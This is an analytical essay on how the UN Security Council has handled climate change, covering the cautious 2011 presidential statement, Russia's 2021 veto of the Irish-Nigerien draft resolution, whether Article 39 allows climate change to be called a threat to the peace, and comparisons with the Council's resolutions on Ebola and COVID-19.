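Palau's representative had called the proposals "modest, constructive and highly achievable". This is doubtful for the formal recognition, but fair for the new envoy and new reports, since both are routine at the UN. Members refused these too, which suggests that they were resisting a continuing role for the Council and not only the word "threat". Weinlich similarly concludes that most countries declared their solidarity with the islands but avoided legitimising further activity by the Council, especially regular activity.

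### Breakthrough or evasion?

Opinion at the time was divided. According to the Center for Climate & Security, optimists thought the statement historic and hoped it would help at the UNFCCC conference in Durban that December, while pessimists dismissed it as watered down. The centre itself called the statement an important step but wanted much bolder action, including the special representative. Kenya and Spain began their speeches by welcoming the text. Weinlich was more sceptical, calling the outcome a small change, and thought the Durban talks would be the main test of whether governments had stopped ignoring the problem.

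It seems more useful to judge the statement against what governments had agreed before than against Durban, because the Council had expressly left the negotiations to the UNFCCC. In 2007 the Council produced no text, whereas in 2011 Russia and China both accepted one that connects climate change with threats to peace. But much of the wording came from the Assembly's 2009 resolution and the Council's own statement of February 2011. The main additions were the two expressions of concern, about existing threats and about lost territory, and both are so cautious that they committed nobody to anything.

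Germany won unanimous agreement largely by reusing language that governments had already accepted elsewhere. Sponsors of a statement on AI could do the same by first agreeing on wording in the General Assembly and then bringing it to the Council. The result would probably be similarly cautious, because a presidential statement can go no further than the least willing member will accept.

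## What did the 2021 draft resolution say, and why did Russia veto it?

On 13 December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft by Ireland and Niger that would have been the Council's first thematic resolution on climate change and security. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, and 113 governments co-sponsored it. The draft imposed no obligations on any state and did not call climate change a threat to the peace. But Russia objected to it as a first step toward something much larger, and one of its diplomats had warned two weeks earlier about the use of Chapter VII.

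### A German draft that never reached a vote

After 2011 the Council discussed climate change only sporadically until July 2018, when Sweden called a debate on it. By February 2021 the Dominican Republic, Germany, Niger and the United Kingdom had each held a meeting on it too. According to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2021), opponents continued to object that the Council was encroaching on the work of other UN bodies, while more and more governments wanted it to deal with climate risks systematically.

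Germany, an elected member in 2019 and 2020, worked with nine other members on a thematic resolution. They wanted a report from the Secretary-General within six months and another every two years, a special representative to coordinate the UN's work on climate and security, and climate advisers in field missions with access to the missions' leaders. German diplomats believed they had the votes, according to Clean Energy Wire's *US halts German Security Council push for UN climate conflict monitoring*, which relays a report by the German news agency dpa.

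China and Russia opposed Germany's draft on climate security, but the United States under President Trump opposed it most strongly. Its ambassador, Kelly Craft, reportedly said that Washington had ordered her mission to block any thematic text on the subject. *Can the UN Security Council Agree on a Climate Security Resolution?*, an International Crisis Group analysis by Pradhan, Eberle and Gowan (2021), reports that American officials made it clear they would veto the draft. Germany shelved it before holding its own debate in July 2020. The Trump administration distrusted UN action on climate change generally, so its reasons probably had more to do with climate policy than with the limits of the Council's mandate.

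### Ireland and Niger try again

The change of president in Washington in January 2021 removed that obstacle. Ireland and Niger became co-penholders of a new draft based on the German one, with help from Norway and Kenya. Twelve members took part in the early talks, all except China, India and Russia.

Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, announced the draft at a Council debate on 23 September (UN Security Council, *8864th meeting*, 2021). He proposed a special representative and a regular report on how climate change threatens peace, and called these steps "just the beginning". Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, told members to stop debating whether the subject belonged in the Council.

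All fifteen members read through the draft on 30 September and held one round of negotiations on 11 October. Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) says the twelve supporters asked only for minor changes, while China expressed "strong reservations" and Russia said it would not engage further on the text. On 29 November the co-penholders began a silence procedure, under which a draft counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. China, India and Russia objected in nearly identical letters. They wrote that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns", and that the discussion belonged in the UNFCCC, which has 197 members and decides by consensus.

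Over the following week the co-penholders met the Russians several times, and apparently all three objectors once, mainly to persuade them rather than to renegotiate. They made one concession, deleting the invitation to the Secretary-General to consider appointing a special representative. Pradhan and colleagues had predicted in October that this might be traded away. They had also warned that concessions on particular clauses would do little to sway a government that opposed the resolution in principle, and they were right about Russia.

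Each side later blamed the other for the failure. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, said the sponsors "did not want to hear any arguments". Geraldine Byrne Nason, the Irish ambassador, pointed to "months of consultations". Both complaints have some merit, since the supporters had settled most of the text before the objectors saw it, but Russia refused to discuss it further after a single round. *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council* (De Coning and Krampe, 2021) concludes that the two sides had largely been talking past each other.

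On 9 December Russia circulated a rival text on the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara that includes Niger. It drew mainly on language from earlier Council texts and referred to the effects of "environmental deterioration, including climate change" on the region's stability. Security Council Report describes it as a draft presidential statement, but at the meeting four days later Russia, China and India all called it a draft resolution. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) says that Russia tabled a resolution just before the vote, so Russia had probably upgraded the text by then. Ireland and Niger did not regard it as a real alternative, and talks on it soon lost momentum. Crisis Group thought it might have been meant to placate Niger or simply to distract. Still, the text shows that Russia was prepared to name climate change among the causes of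 instability in a particular region.

### What the draft said

The draft by Ireland and Niger, S/2021/990 (UN Security Council, 2021), has a long preamble and seventeen numbered paragraphs. Much of the preamble repeats what governments had already accepted. It recalls the presidential statement of 2011 and the General Assembly's phrase "possible security implications", and lists places where the Council had already mentioned climate change, from Somalia and Mali to Cyprus and Iraq. It also acknowledges the UNFCCC and the 2015 Paris Agreement as the "primary" forums for negotiating the global response.

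The drafters made their boldest claim in the middle of the preamble, where they wrote that droughts, floods, rising seas and other effects of climate change "can lead to" shortages and displacement, "potentially leading to social tension" and adding to the risk of future conflicts, "and posing a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". This is stronger than the 2011 wording because it drops the phrase "in the long run" and the restriction to "certain existing threats". But it is still qualified by "can" and "potentially", and it uses "key risk" where the Charter has "threat". The preamble does use the word "threats" elsewhere, for example where the Council would have welcomed regional responses to "climate-related security threats", but it contains no finding by the Council that climate change is a threat. A speaker named Getschel had earlier appealed to the Council for a resolution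 formally recognising climate change as a threat to international peace and security, according to Security Council Report's *July 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020).

The 2021 draft did not mention the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which the Council had quoted in 2011. China complained about the omission after the vote. The sponsors may have thought the principle irrelevant to a text that did not deal with emissions. But the Council had already accepted the phrase, so they could easily have repeated it, and it was the one many developing countries cared about most.

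The draft's numbered paragraphs are mostly instructions to UN staff. By the time of the vote, the sponsors were asking for much less than Germany had asked for.

| | German draft, 2020 | First Irish-Nigerien draft, September 2021 | Draft put to the vote, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report by the Secretary-General | Within six months, then every two years | Within two years | Once, within 24 months |
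| Special representative | Appoint one | Consider appointing one | Not mentioned |
| Climate experts in missions | Advisers with access to mission leaders | Encouraged | Encouraged "as appropriate" |

The report was to cover only countries and regions already on the Council's agenda and recommend ways to deal with climate-related security risks there. The Secretary-General was also to ensure that "relevant personnel" in peacekeeping had appropriate training on these risks "within existing resources", meaning without new money from the Council. The draft encouraged missions to include climate change in their analysis "within their existing mandates". Other paragraphs concerned mediation, data, cooperation with scientists and the missions' own environmental impact, and one would have welcomed an informal group of Council members that was already studying climate risks.

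Paragraph 2, which Russia quoted at the meeting, goes furthest. It would have had the Secretary-General make climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's plans for preventing conflict. Unlike many other paragraphs, it isn't qualified by "when relevant" or "as appropriate".

The draft does not require any state to cut emissions, and it mentions mitigation only in the preamble, which says that acting early can help to prevent conflict. States are "encouraged" to take climate risks into account and "urged" to train their staff. The verb "decides" occurs once, in the final paragraph, where the Council would have decided to "remain actively seized" of the matter, the usual formula for keeping a subject under consideration.

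De Coning and Krampe describe the draft's main purpose as symbolic and compare the draft with resolution 1325 of 2000 on women, peace and security, which gave diplomats and UN officials a text to cite for the next two decades. The sponsors hoped for a similar effect, so an opponent could reasonably think the draft mattered more than its mild wording suggested.

### A mistaken press release

The draft contains no determination under Article 39 and does not mention Chapter VII. Yet the United Nations press release *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* says twice that the Council was acting under Chapter VII when it rejected the draft.

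The press release's reference to Chapter VII is almost certainly a mistake. In the official record, the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), the president puts the draft to the vote, and no speaker mentions Chapter VII before or afterwards. The press release is marked as not an official record, and it contains at least one other error, giving the number of co-sponsors as 131 in one place and 113 in others. The mistake is unfortunate because anyone who relied on the press release would think that the sponsors had tried to do what Russia accused them of preparing.

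### The vote and the explanations

Twelve Council members voted for the draft: Estonia, France, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Niger, Norway, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tunisia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. India has no veto, so Russia's vote alone defeated the draft.

The draft had 113 co-sponsors, which Crisis Group calls the second-longest list for any draft in the Council's history, after the 134 for the 2014 resolution on Ebola. Some governments tried to join after the deadline. The co-sponsors included 26 of the 54 African members of the UN and nearly two thirds of those in Latin America and the Caribbean. Many members of the Group of 77 therefore supported what the group had protested against in 2007. Nigeria, whose doubts Germany had to overcome in 2011, co-sponsored the draft, but Pakistan and Cuba, which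 had sent the two protest letters, did not.

Nebenzia replied that 80 countries had not supported the draft. Eighty of the UN's 193 members did not co-sponsor it, but not all of them opposed it. France, Kenya and Vietnam were among the 80, and all three voted in favour.

India's explanation was largely about climate policy. Its ambassador, T.S. Tirumurti, accused the sponsors of distracting attention from developed countries' broken promises, and asked for $1 trillion in climate finance. He said the draft's only real purpose was to bring climate change within the Council's remit, so that a few states could take decisions without most developing countries. He accepted that climate change "may even have exacerbated conflicts" in the Sahel, but thought it misleading to view those conflicts through the lens of climate change. He also asked what governments could do under the draft that they could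 not do under the UNFCCC.

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, gave a fairly good answer to that question when she said that only the Council could ensure that its peacekeeping and conflict-prevention work took account of the effects of climate change. The UNFCCC does not run peacekeeping missions. Its parties had not addressed the link between climate and conflict at their annual conferences, according to Crisis Group's *Time for the UN Security Council to Act on Climate Security* (2021). Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on the COVID-19 pandemic when the World Health Organization already existed. His question is a strong reply to the encroachment objection, at least when the objection comes from members that had voted for those resolutions.

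China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that climate change could affect peace and security but that how it did so was "far from clear". He wanted the Council to continue addressing climate change in connection with particular countries. He also proposed that the Council monitor whether developed countries kept their climate promises, and that the Secretary-General appoint an envoy for climate finance. These proposals seem inconsistent with China's view that the Council is the wrong forum, and Crisis Group took the monitoring proposal as a dig at the Western sponsors.

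China abstained, although it had objected to the draft in writing. Other members had warned that a vote against the draft could damage China's standing in climate diplomacy, which may explain the abstention. Some of them had also hoped that Russia would let the text through if China did, but Russia vetoed it without China.

Kenya voted in favour but refused to co-sponsor the draft. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, said there was a "profound risk" in adopting it without broad agreement. A month earlier, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, African states had accepted a disappointing outcome for the sake of consensus, and he wondered why some of the countries responsible for that outcome were now so eager to act in the Security Council. France feared that a veto would set back the whole discussion and had urged Ireland to avoid a confrontation, whereas the United States seems to have favoured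 a tougher approach.

### Russia's arguments

Nebenzia said that the draft would establish a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and international security. This is wrong about most of the text. The drafters wrote that climate change "can" contribute to conflict, asked for a report on specific countries and regions, and told missions to stay within their mandates. Byrne Nason said the draft was about the conflicts on the Council's agenda, "no more, no less", and Abarry denied that Niger had ever blamed insecurity on climate change alone. But the objection has some merit when applied to paragraph 2, which would have made climate risk a "central component" of conflict prevention even in places where it mattered little. The sponsors could have added "where relevant" there without losing much, but the change probably would not have won Russia's vote, since Russia had refused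 to engage.

Nebenzia also argued that the subject would distract the Council from the real causes of conflict, which he said included foreign military interventions and the legacy of colonial rule. The Council does have limited time, and governments can find it convenient to blame the weather, as Sudan's 2011 speech about Darfur suggests. However, his claim that Western states were using greenhouse gases to shift responsibility onto developing countries is hard to follow, because blaming emissions tends to implicate the countries that industrialised first, as India said at the same meeting. A cause of conflict can also be worth knowing about without being the main one. Russia's own Sahel text treated climate change as one problem among several, which is close to what the sponsors meant by calling it a "risk multiplier".

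Nebenzia also complained that the people making the assessments would be unqualified. In *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia*, the Russian mission's English version of the speech, he mocks the idea that peacekeepers could measure the impact of climate change on a place after a few "career enhancement trainings", and says climate research should be left to climate scientists. The draft encouraged cooperation with researchers and called for the use of data from UN agencies and universities; it did not propose that soldiers do climate science. Yet the worry about capacity was reasonable, because only the mission in Somalia had an official assigned to climate risks, and the Council would have provided no extra money. Germany had proposed the obvious remedy, more experts, in a 2020 draft, but Russia had not supported that draft either.

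This complaint also conflicts somewhat with the objectors' letters. If the science was unclear, a report by the Secretary-General was a sensible way to improve it. Byrne Nason made roughly this argument when she said the Council needed a framework for gathering evidence. Russia could answer that the draft prejudged the result by calling climate change a "key risk" before anyone had written the report. That seems a fair criticism of the preamble, but a weak reason to reject the report.

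Nebenzia's argument with the widest implications was that the draft would be a "ticking time bomb". Since every country feels the effects of climate change, he said, members could use the draft as a pretext to put virtually any country they disliked on the Council's agenda. Little in the text supports this. The report was limited to places already on the agenda, and another paragraph stressed coordination with host countries so that assessments would "respond to their needs and objectives". One paragraph did go further, encouraging states and UN bodies to consider climate risks in "affected countries" generally. But nine members can already add a country to the agenda without such a resolution, and at most the draft would have given them a better argument for doing so. Being on the agenda also imposes no obligations. To impose any, the Council would have to vote again, and Russia could use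 its veto.

### The fear of coercion

The talk of pretexts reflected a concern about what the Council might do next. During the October negotiations, India and Russia had both warned against a "securitised" approach that could end in coercive measures. Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, made the clearest public statement of this concern at a press briefing on 30 November. Asked about the draft, he said that bringing climate change to the Council and trying to use mechanisms such as Chapter VII "might be very dangerous". He added that it might create more divisions and controversy in the effort to combat climate change, according to the transcript, UNifeed's *UN / RUSSIAN AMBASSADOR POLYANSKIY* (2021). He neither claimed that the draft invoked Chapter VII nor described any particular sanctions.

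The draft's text did not justify the fear, but concern about where it might lead was harder to dismiss. Council texts build on earlier ones, and this draft began by recalling the cautious statement of 2011. The Council had also already bound every state by general resolutions on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The sponsors' speeches can't have eased the concern. Byrne Nason tried to reassure members by calling the draft "a modest first step", which implied that more steps would follow. After the vote she described the instability that climate change causes as "a real and present threat" to international peace and security. Estonia's representative used similar language, although the draft they had supported did not. Kimani urged the Council to have "the moral courage to also deal with the major emitters".

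However, no sponsor proposed sanctions or any other coercive measure. Several of the largest emitters are permanent members, and Security Council Report thought it highly unlikely that they would ever agree to sanction themselves. Russia and China therefore had little reason to fear such measures against themselves.

A future Council could in theory impose rules on states without a veto, such as India, Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa, that the permanent members would never accept for themselves. Indonesia and South Africa had refused to back the German draft in 2020, and Pradhan and colleagues report that South Africa was apparently worried the Council might eventually try to legislate on the environment. Crisis Group's *The U.N. Security Council Finally Considers Weighing In on Climate Security* (2021) suggests that some large non-Western economies feared interference in their industrial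 policies, but notes that the draft did nothing to prepare for such interference. The prospect was remote, since any of the five permanent members could still have vetoed it. But the concern was rational for these governments, and the sponsors could not remove it by weakening the text, because the concern was about later resolutions.

### A weaker text than a determination

The draft that Council members voted on dealt with reports, training and analysis, and its preamble included the words "key risk". It did not determine that climate change was a threat to the peace, although *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* (Peltz, 2021), an Associated Press report, described it as "casting climate change as a threat to international peace and security". The Council has never voted on such a determination.

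Russia would very probably also have vetoed a determination that climate change is a threat to the peace, since its objections to general links, pretexts and coercion apply even more strongly to a determination. It is harder to predict who would have voted in favour. Kenya was uneasy about adopting even this draft without consensus, and other supporters might have hesitated over a text that gave the Council access to Chapter VII powers. The draft's twelve votes and 113 co-sponsors are therefore not evidence of equal support for a determination.

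The objectors' reasons also differ in how far they might apply to AI. Before the vote, Security Council Report noted that every member of the Council, including the three sceptics, regarded climate change as an existential threat to human civilisation. The members still disagreed about whether the Council should deal with it. Russia and China could accept references to climate change in texts on particular regions but resisted a general text on the subject, and they could take the same position on AI. India's demands for climate finance and the American veto threat of 2020 were much more specific to climate policy, so we can infer little from them about how either country would vote on another subject.

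## Could the Council lawfully have called climate change a threat to the peace?

The Council very probably could have lawfully called climate change a threat to the peace. It has wide discretion under Article 39, and several international lawyers have argued in detail that climate change falls within it. Their critics have mostly doubted whether such a determination would be wise or useful, rather than whether it would be lawful.

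Still, three features of climate change seem to count against determining that it is a threat to the peace. No single party is responsible for it, much of the harm lies in the future, and emissions lead to violence only through a long chain of causes. Each feature might put climate change outside Article 39 altogether, or might only make it harder to win enough votes. The Council's record on disease helps show which, because an epidemic is not an armed attack either. In 2014 the Council called an Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security, but it used weaker language about HIV and COVID-19, which killed far more people.

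### The legal case for a determination

In *Climate Change and the Security Council*, a working paper written shortly before the 2007 debate, Penny argues that the Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council's practice has given the term its meaning. The Council first used it for dangers that crossed borders, then for civil wars and humanitarian disasters, and from 2001 for terrorism in general, without limits of place or time. Climate change is likely to drive refugees across borders, worsen existing conflicts and submerge some island states. The Council had often cited refugee flows when it invoked Chapter VII, and Penny thinks that large flows alone would justify determining that a threat to the peace exists.

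He also cites a presidential statement of January 1992, which the Council later reaffirmed in resolution 1540. In it, Council members named ecological problems among the "non-military sources of instability" that had become threats to peace and security. In general terms, members thus went further in 1992 than they were willing to go on climate change in 2011. They did not determine that any particular danger was a threat to the peace, but the statement makes it hard to argue that environmental dangers are by their nature outside the Council's remit.

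Penny adds that states acquiesced when the Council extended the meaning of "threat to the peace" in the past, so a further extension would probably withstand a legal challenge. This argument is weaker for climate change than he suggests. A government that accepted binding rules on terrorist financing did not also accept a finding about greenhouse gases, and two large groups of states objected in 2007 even to the Council debating the subject. Opinion had shifted by 2021, but there is no clear evidence that states would have accepted a determination that climate change was a threat to the peace.

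Nevitt (2021), in *Is Climate Change a Threat to International Peace and Security?*, argues that the Council could and should make the determination. Much of his case concerns four atoll states, Kiribati, the Maldives, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu, which scientists expect to become uninhabitable by the middle of the century. The Charter is based on the sovereign equality of its members, so he thinks the Council would damage its own legitimacy by doing nothing while some of them disappear. This argument supports the legal case as well as the moral one, because the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges held that the Council must stay within the Charter's Purposes and Principles, and acting to preserve member states would be well within them.

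Wilson's *Climate Change as a 'Threat to the Peace'* relies more on human security, which means protecting people from hunger, disease and repression as well as states from attack. He thinks the Council has already moved a long way in this direction, for example by treating human rights abuses and the overthrow of elected governments as threats. He sees two benefits in a determination on climate change. It would mark climate change as one of the gravest problems states face, and it would let the Council bind governments that had not agreed to a treaty or were ignoring one.

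Voigt (2009), in *Security in a 'Warming World'*, examines the Council's powers to impose sanctions, to legislate, to condemn what states do or fail to do, and to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The Council can use the last two without first determining that a threat to the peace exists. Shirley Scott and Charlotte Ku edited a 2018 book on the premise that the Council would almost inevitably become more involved in climate change, according to Planetary Security Initiative's *A new forthcoming book on Climate Change and the UN Security Council* (2018). Involvement can fall far short of a determination, however, and Ku (2019), in *Complex Climate Emergencies and the UN Security Council*, still described when and how the Council might act as an open question.

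### Doubts about competence and usefulness

The most careful legal objection is that Article 39 refers to a "threat to the peace", while Article 24 gives the Council general responsibility for "international peace and security". In *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, Pobjie (2021) argues that threats to each are separate categories, though lawyers often treat them as the same, and that it is reasonable to require a danger to be both more likely and more serious before it counts under Article 39. On her account, pandemics and the climate crisis belong under Article 24, and the Council could still make binding decisions about them, but outside Chapter VII.

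Pobjie concludes that the Council has never made an Article 39 determination about a disease, not even in the Ebola resolution. If she is right, supporters of a determination on climate change lose their best precedent. Nevitt reads the same resolution as a clear use of Article 39.

Nevitt's reading seems slightly better. Pobjie notes that the Council found a "threat to international peace and security" in Somalia, Rwanda and Haiti and then used Chapter VII, so it has not kept to her distinction. In the Ebola resolution it also used the verb "determine", as Article 39 does. But members did not say they were acting under Chapter VII, and Pobjie suggests that such vagueness can be deliberate when they disagree. Even if her reading is right, it does not show that the Council lacked the power to make such a determination about Ebola or the climate. She accepts that the choice between the two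 labels is primarily political.

Some scholars also doubt that the Council would do any good. Nevitt cites Catherine Tinker, who argued in 1992 that environmental security was not a matter for the Council, partly because sanctions often hurt a country's citizens more than its leaders. Conca, Thwaites and Lee (2017) think that the Council as it now works is poorly suited to many of the roles proposed for it, but that acting on climate change could help reform it. According to *Debating Climate Threats at the UN Security Council*, some researchers fear that security language could militarise climate policy and remove it from ordinary political argument.

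These are good reasons for caution, but they mainly concern what would follow a determination. Nevitt, who supports a determination, grades the possible steps by how much they would strain the Council's legitimacy. He rates the concern as low for mentioning climate risks in ordinary resolutions, medium for a determination, medium to high for targeted sanctions, high for climate legislation that binds every state, and "extraordinarily high" for military force. The grades are only his judgement, but they separate calling something a threat from coercing states because of it. Opponents of the 2021 draft tended to treat the two as the same.

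### Three diseases, three descriptions

The Council's first resolution on a disease was resolution 1308 of July 2000, on HIV/AIDS. Members stressed that the epidemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". Nobody seems to regard this as a determination of a threat to the peace. In 2011 the Council called HIV "one of the most formidable challenges" to the development and stability of societies, but again made no such determination.

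Ebola spread rapidly through West Africa in the summer of 2014. In August the presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea asked the UN for help. In resolution 2177, adopted unanimously at an emergency meeting on 18 September, the Council determined that the outbreak's unprecedented extent "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". It said the disease was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and, unless contained, could lead to more civil unrest and social tension.

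The Council then called on states to lift the travel and border restrictions they had imposed because of Ebola, let supplies and medical staff through, give the public accurate information, and send field hospitals, laboratories and other equipment. Negri notes in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532* that the Council also recognised the leading role of the World Health Organization (WHO) and urged states to follow its recommendations. This was a sensible answer to the encroachment objection, since the Council lent its authority to the responsible body instead of replacing it.

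The Council was much slower to act on COVID-19. Estonia proposed a press statement on 18 March 2020, a week after the WHO had described the outbreak as a pandemic, but some members thought this went beyond the Council's mandate, according to *International Peace and Security, and Pandemics*. On 23 March Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire, so that aid could get through and governments could concentrate on the virus. Members then argued for three months over a resolution supporting the appeal, because the United States objected to any mention of the WHO and China rejected American wording about transparency and accountability. Crisis Group reports that many of the armed groups that had welcomed the appeal meanwhile went back to fighting.

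On 1 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2532, after members had removed everything that Washington and Beijing disputed. The Council described the pandemic as "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". That phrase comes from Article 33, in the Charter's chapter on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which suggests that members were avoiding Article 39. *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law, regards the text as a step back from the resolution on Ebola. In *The UN Security Council and Non-Traditional Security Threats*, Goodwin thinks that the failures of the COVID-19 response dampen hopes for Council action on climate change.

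It would be hard to argue that COVID-19 was less dangerous than Ebola, so the weaker wording cannot reflect the size of the danger. The weaker wording did not lead to weaker demands either. The Council only "called on" states to act in the Ebola resolution, but in 2020 it demanded an immediate ceasefire in every conflict on its agenda. Negri observes that this demand looks like a provisional measure under Article 40, which is part of Chapter VII. Members can therefore decide how much to ask of states separately from whether to use the stronger label.

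### No single culprit

Under Article 39, the Council must find that a threat exists but need not identify a wrongdoer. Its Ebola resolution called the outbreak a threat, though no one had deliberately caused it. Even if one accepts Pobjie's reading of that resolution, the Council's general findings on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction did not depend on naming a particular state or group. The Council can therefore determine that a threat exists even when there is no single culprit.

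Causation matters more when the Council wants to impose duties, because it then has to decide who owes them. Penny draws on resolution 1373 of 2001. Before then, a state might be responsible for financing a particular attack, but it had no clear general duty to stop people on its territory from raising money for terrorism. The Council created that duty for every state, on the basis that the money would eventually harm some country, though nobody could yet say which. Penny argues that the Council could likewise require every state to cut emissions without tracing any one country's gases to a particular flood. It could also ask more of some states than of others, as the climate treaties do.

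The comparison with resolution 1373 works legally, but it leaves out why that resolution passed so easily. Hardly any government openly defends terrorist financing, and most give up fairly little by stopping it, whereas nearly every economy burns fossil fuels.

Nevitt tries to narrow down the possible targets by looking for "climate rogue states", a term he borrows from the lawyer Craig Martin. His main examples are Brazil, for failing to protect the Amazon rainforest under President Bolsonaro, and Saudi Arabia, whose state oil company Aramco accounted for 4.38 per cent of the world's emissions between 1965 and 2017, a large share for one company but a small part of the total. China and the United States, the largest emitters, could veto any measure against themselves, but Brazil and Saudi Arabia could not. Sanctions on Brazil or Saudi Arabia alone might be lawful, but they would look like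 the selective enforcement that many developing countries fear.

The political difficulty with calling climate change a threat to the peace is mainly that many states are responsible for it, including permanent members of the Council. Blame also complicated the Council's response to COVID-19. The pandemic could endanger peace without anyone being at fault, but the American and Chinese governments were quarrelling about how China had handled it, and that delayed the resolution for months.

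### Harm that is largely in the future

Under Article 39 the Council determines the "existence" of a threat, and a threat can exist before anyone has suffered harm. This is the ordinary meaning of "threat", and it fits the Charter's aim of preventing threats as well as removing them. In resolution 1540 the Council acted to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, without waiting for an attack. Future harm also mattered in the Ebola resolution, as members were partly worried about unrest that might follow if the outbreak continued. Penny applies the same reasoning to the climate, saying that a threat is no less real because the harm has not fully arrived.

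But the Charter seems to distinguish between nearer and more distant dangers. Under Chapter VI, the Council can investigate a situation that is merely likely to endanger peace and recommend ways to settle it. Pobjie cites two commentators on the Charter, Goodrich and Simons, who wrote in 1955 that the distinction was mainly one of "immediacy and seriousness". On that view, the COVID-19 wording would suit the more distant effects of climate change better than a determination of a threat to the peace would. Nevitt proposes that wording as a fallback if members cannot agree on more.

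The Charter does not say how imminent a threat to the peace must be. Heatwaves and droughts are already doing damage, while the worst flooding from climate change may be decades off. The Council could address this timing problem by making a narrower determination about one effect, such as the loss of the four atoll states' territory. Nevitt mentions this possibility only in a footnote, but it seems more promising than a finding about climate change as a whole. Members would have specific places to discuss, scientific estimates of when people will have to leave, and governments that want the Council's attention.

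Penny also argues that scientific uncertainty about what causes climate change and how best to remedy it would not prevent the Council from acting. He relies partly on the precautionary principle in the UNFCCC, under which states should not postpone measures against serious damage for lack of full certainty, and partly on the Yugoslavia tribunal, which held that failure does not make the Council's measures unlawful. The tribunal's point is correct but does not fully answer the doubt, because it concerns whether a remedy works, and the Council must still find that a threat exists.

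A determination is harder to win when the harm is far off. Nevitt contrasts the rapid spread of Ebola with the slow rise of the sea, and suggests that a sudden disaster, such as the collapse of an Antarctic ice sheet, could spur the Council to act, as the attacks of September 2001 did on terrorism. He expects the danger to the atoll states to keep climate change before the Council even without such a shock. The Council's record on disease gives some support to the idea that speed matters, since HIV was slow and received weaker wording than Ebola or COVID-19. But urgency did not produce a determination on COVID-19, and the Council made one on weapons of mass destruction without a comparable shock.

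### From a warmer climate to violence

The Council has never set a standard of proof for the causes of a threat. When it invoked Chapter VII over humanitarian disasters in the 1990s, it usually mentioned refugees or the risk of a wider war to show that the danger was international. Penny concedes that some of these findings, such as those on Somalia and Haiti, strained credibility. He quotes another lawyer, Steven Ratner, who thought the Council mentioned these international effects to placate states like China, which did not want it to promote democracy in the name of peace. A long causal chain has not stopped the Council before. Its reasoning on Ebola also went from disease to weakened institutions to unrest.

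Climate change is usually described as a "threat multiplier", and *Völkerrechtsblog's Climate change in the Security Council* asks how a multiplier fits Article 39 at all. The objection that a multiplier is by definition not the threat itself would also exclude Ebola, which endangered peace mainly through its effects on fragile states, yet the Council said that the outbreak constituted a threat. The atoll states raise a harder question, because they could lose their territory without a war, and it is unclear whether the peaceful disappearance of a country is a threat to the *peace*. On Wilson's human-security view it could be, but a state that reads the Charter as a treaty about armed conflict would probably disagree.

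In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (*Nature*, 2019), Mach and colleagues made the best-known attempt to judge how strongly climate is linked to armed conflict. They questioned eleven experts from political science, economics, geography and other fields, first individually and then as a group, and asked for numerical estimates. They chose experts who disagreed because earlier studies had reached conflicting results.

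All eleven agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of the risk of such conflict that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. They thought that poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence mattered much more. On average, they put the chance that climate change would substantially increase the risk of conflict at 13 per cent if the world warms by 2°C and 26 per cent if it warms by 4°C.

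These figures are the informed judgements of only eleven people, not measurements. The research behind them also has weaknesses. In *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that scholars had concentrated on places that were already violent or easy to study, which makes a link between climate and conflict more likely to appear. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2022 that extreme weather had made conflicts somewhat longer, worse or more frequent in some regions, but that the statistical association was weak and other causes dominated.

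In their letters of November 2021, China, India and Russia claimed that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns". This is literally true, because hardly any researcher equates the two. But if the three governments meant that there was no good evidence of a link, they were wrong. Even a panel whose members were chosen because they disagreed had accepted in 2019 that there was a link. The draft's sponsors were closer to the evidence when they wrote that climate change "can" and "potentially" adds to the risk of conflict. A determination that climate change was a threat to the peace would have been harder to justify. A factor that influenced perhaps a tenth of past conflict risk is worth planning for, but opponents could fairly ask why the Council should single it out when poverty and bad government matter more.

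The evidence therefore makes a general determination harder to defend, but not unlawful. Better evidence probably would not have changed the 2021 vote, because Russia had other objections that research on conflict could not answer.

### Why Ebola was easier

The Ebola resolution differed from any likely climate change resolution in several ways besides its wording. The COVID-19 case falls between the two, so it helps show which differences mattered.

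| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A group of African countries | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Beginning | A recent outbreak | A recent outbreak | Gradual, with no clear date |
| Who asked for action | The presidents of the three worst-affected countries | The Secretary-General | Pacific island states, while many other developing countries objected |
| End point | Containment of the outbreak | The end of the pandemic | None for decades |
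| Coercion | None | A demand for a ceasefire, without sanctions | None in the 2021 draft, but opponents feared it later |
| Permanent members | None stood accused | The United States and China were in dispute | They include the largest emitters |
| The Council's words | "constitutes a threat" | "likely to endanger" | "may, in the long run, aggravate" threats (2011) |

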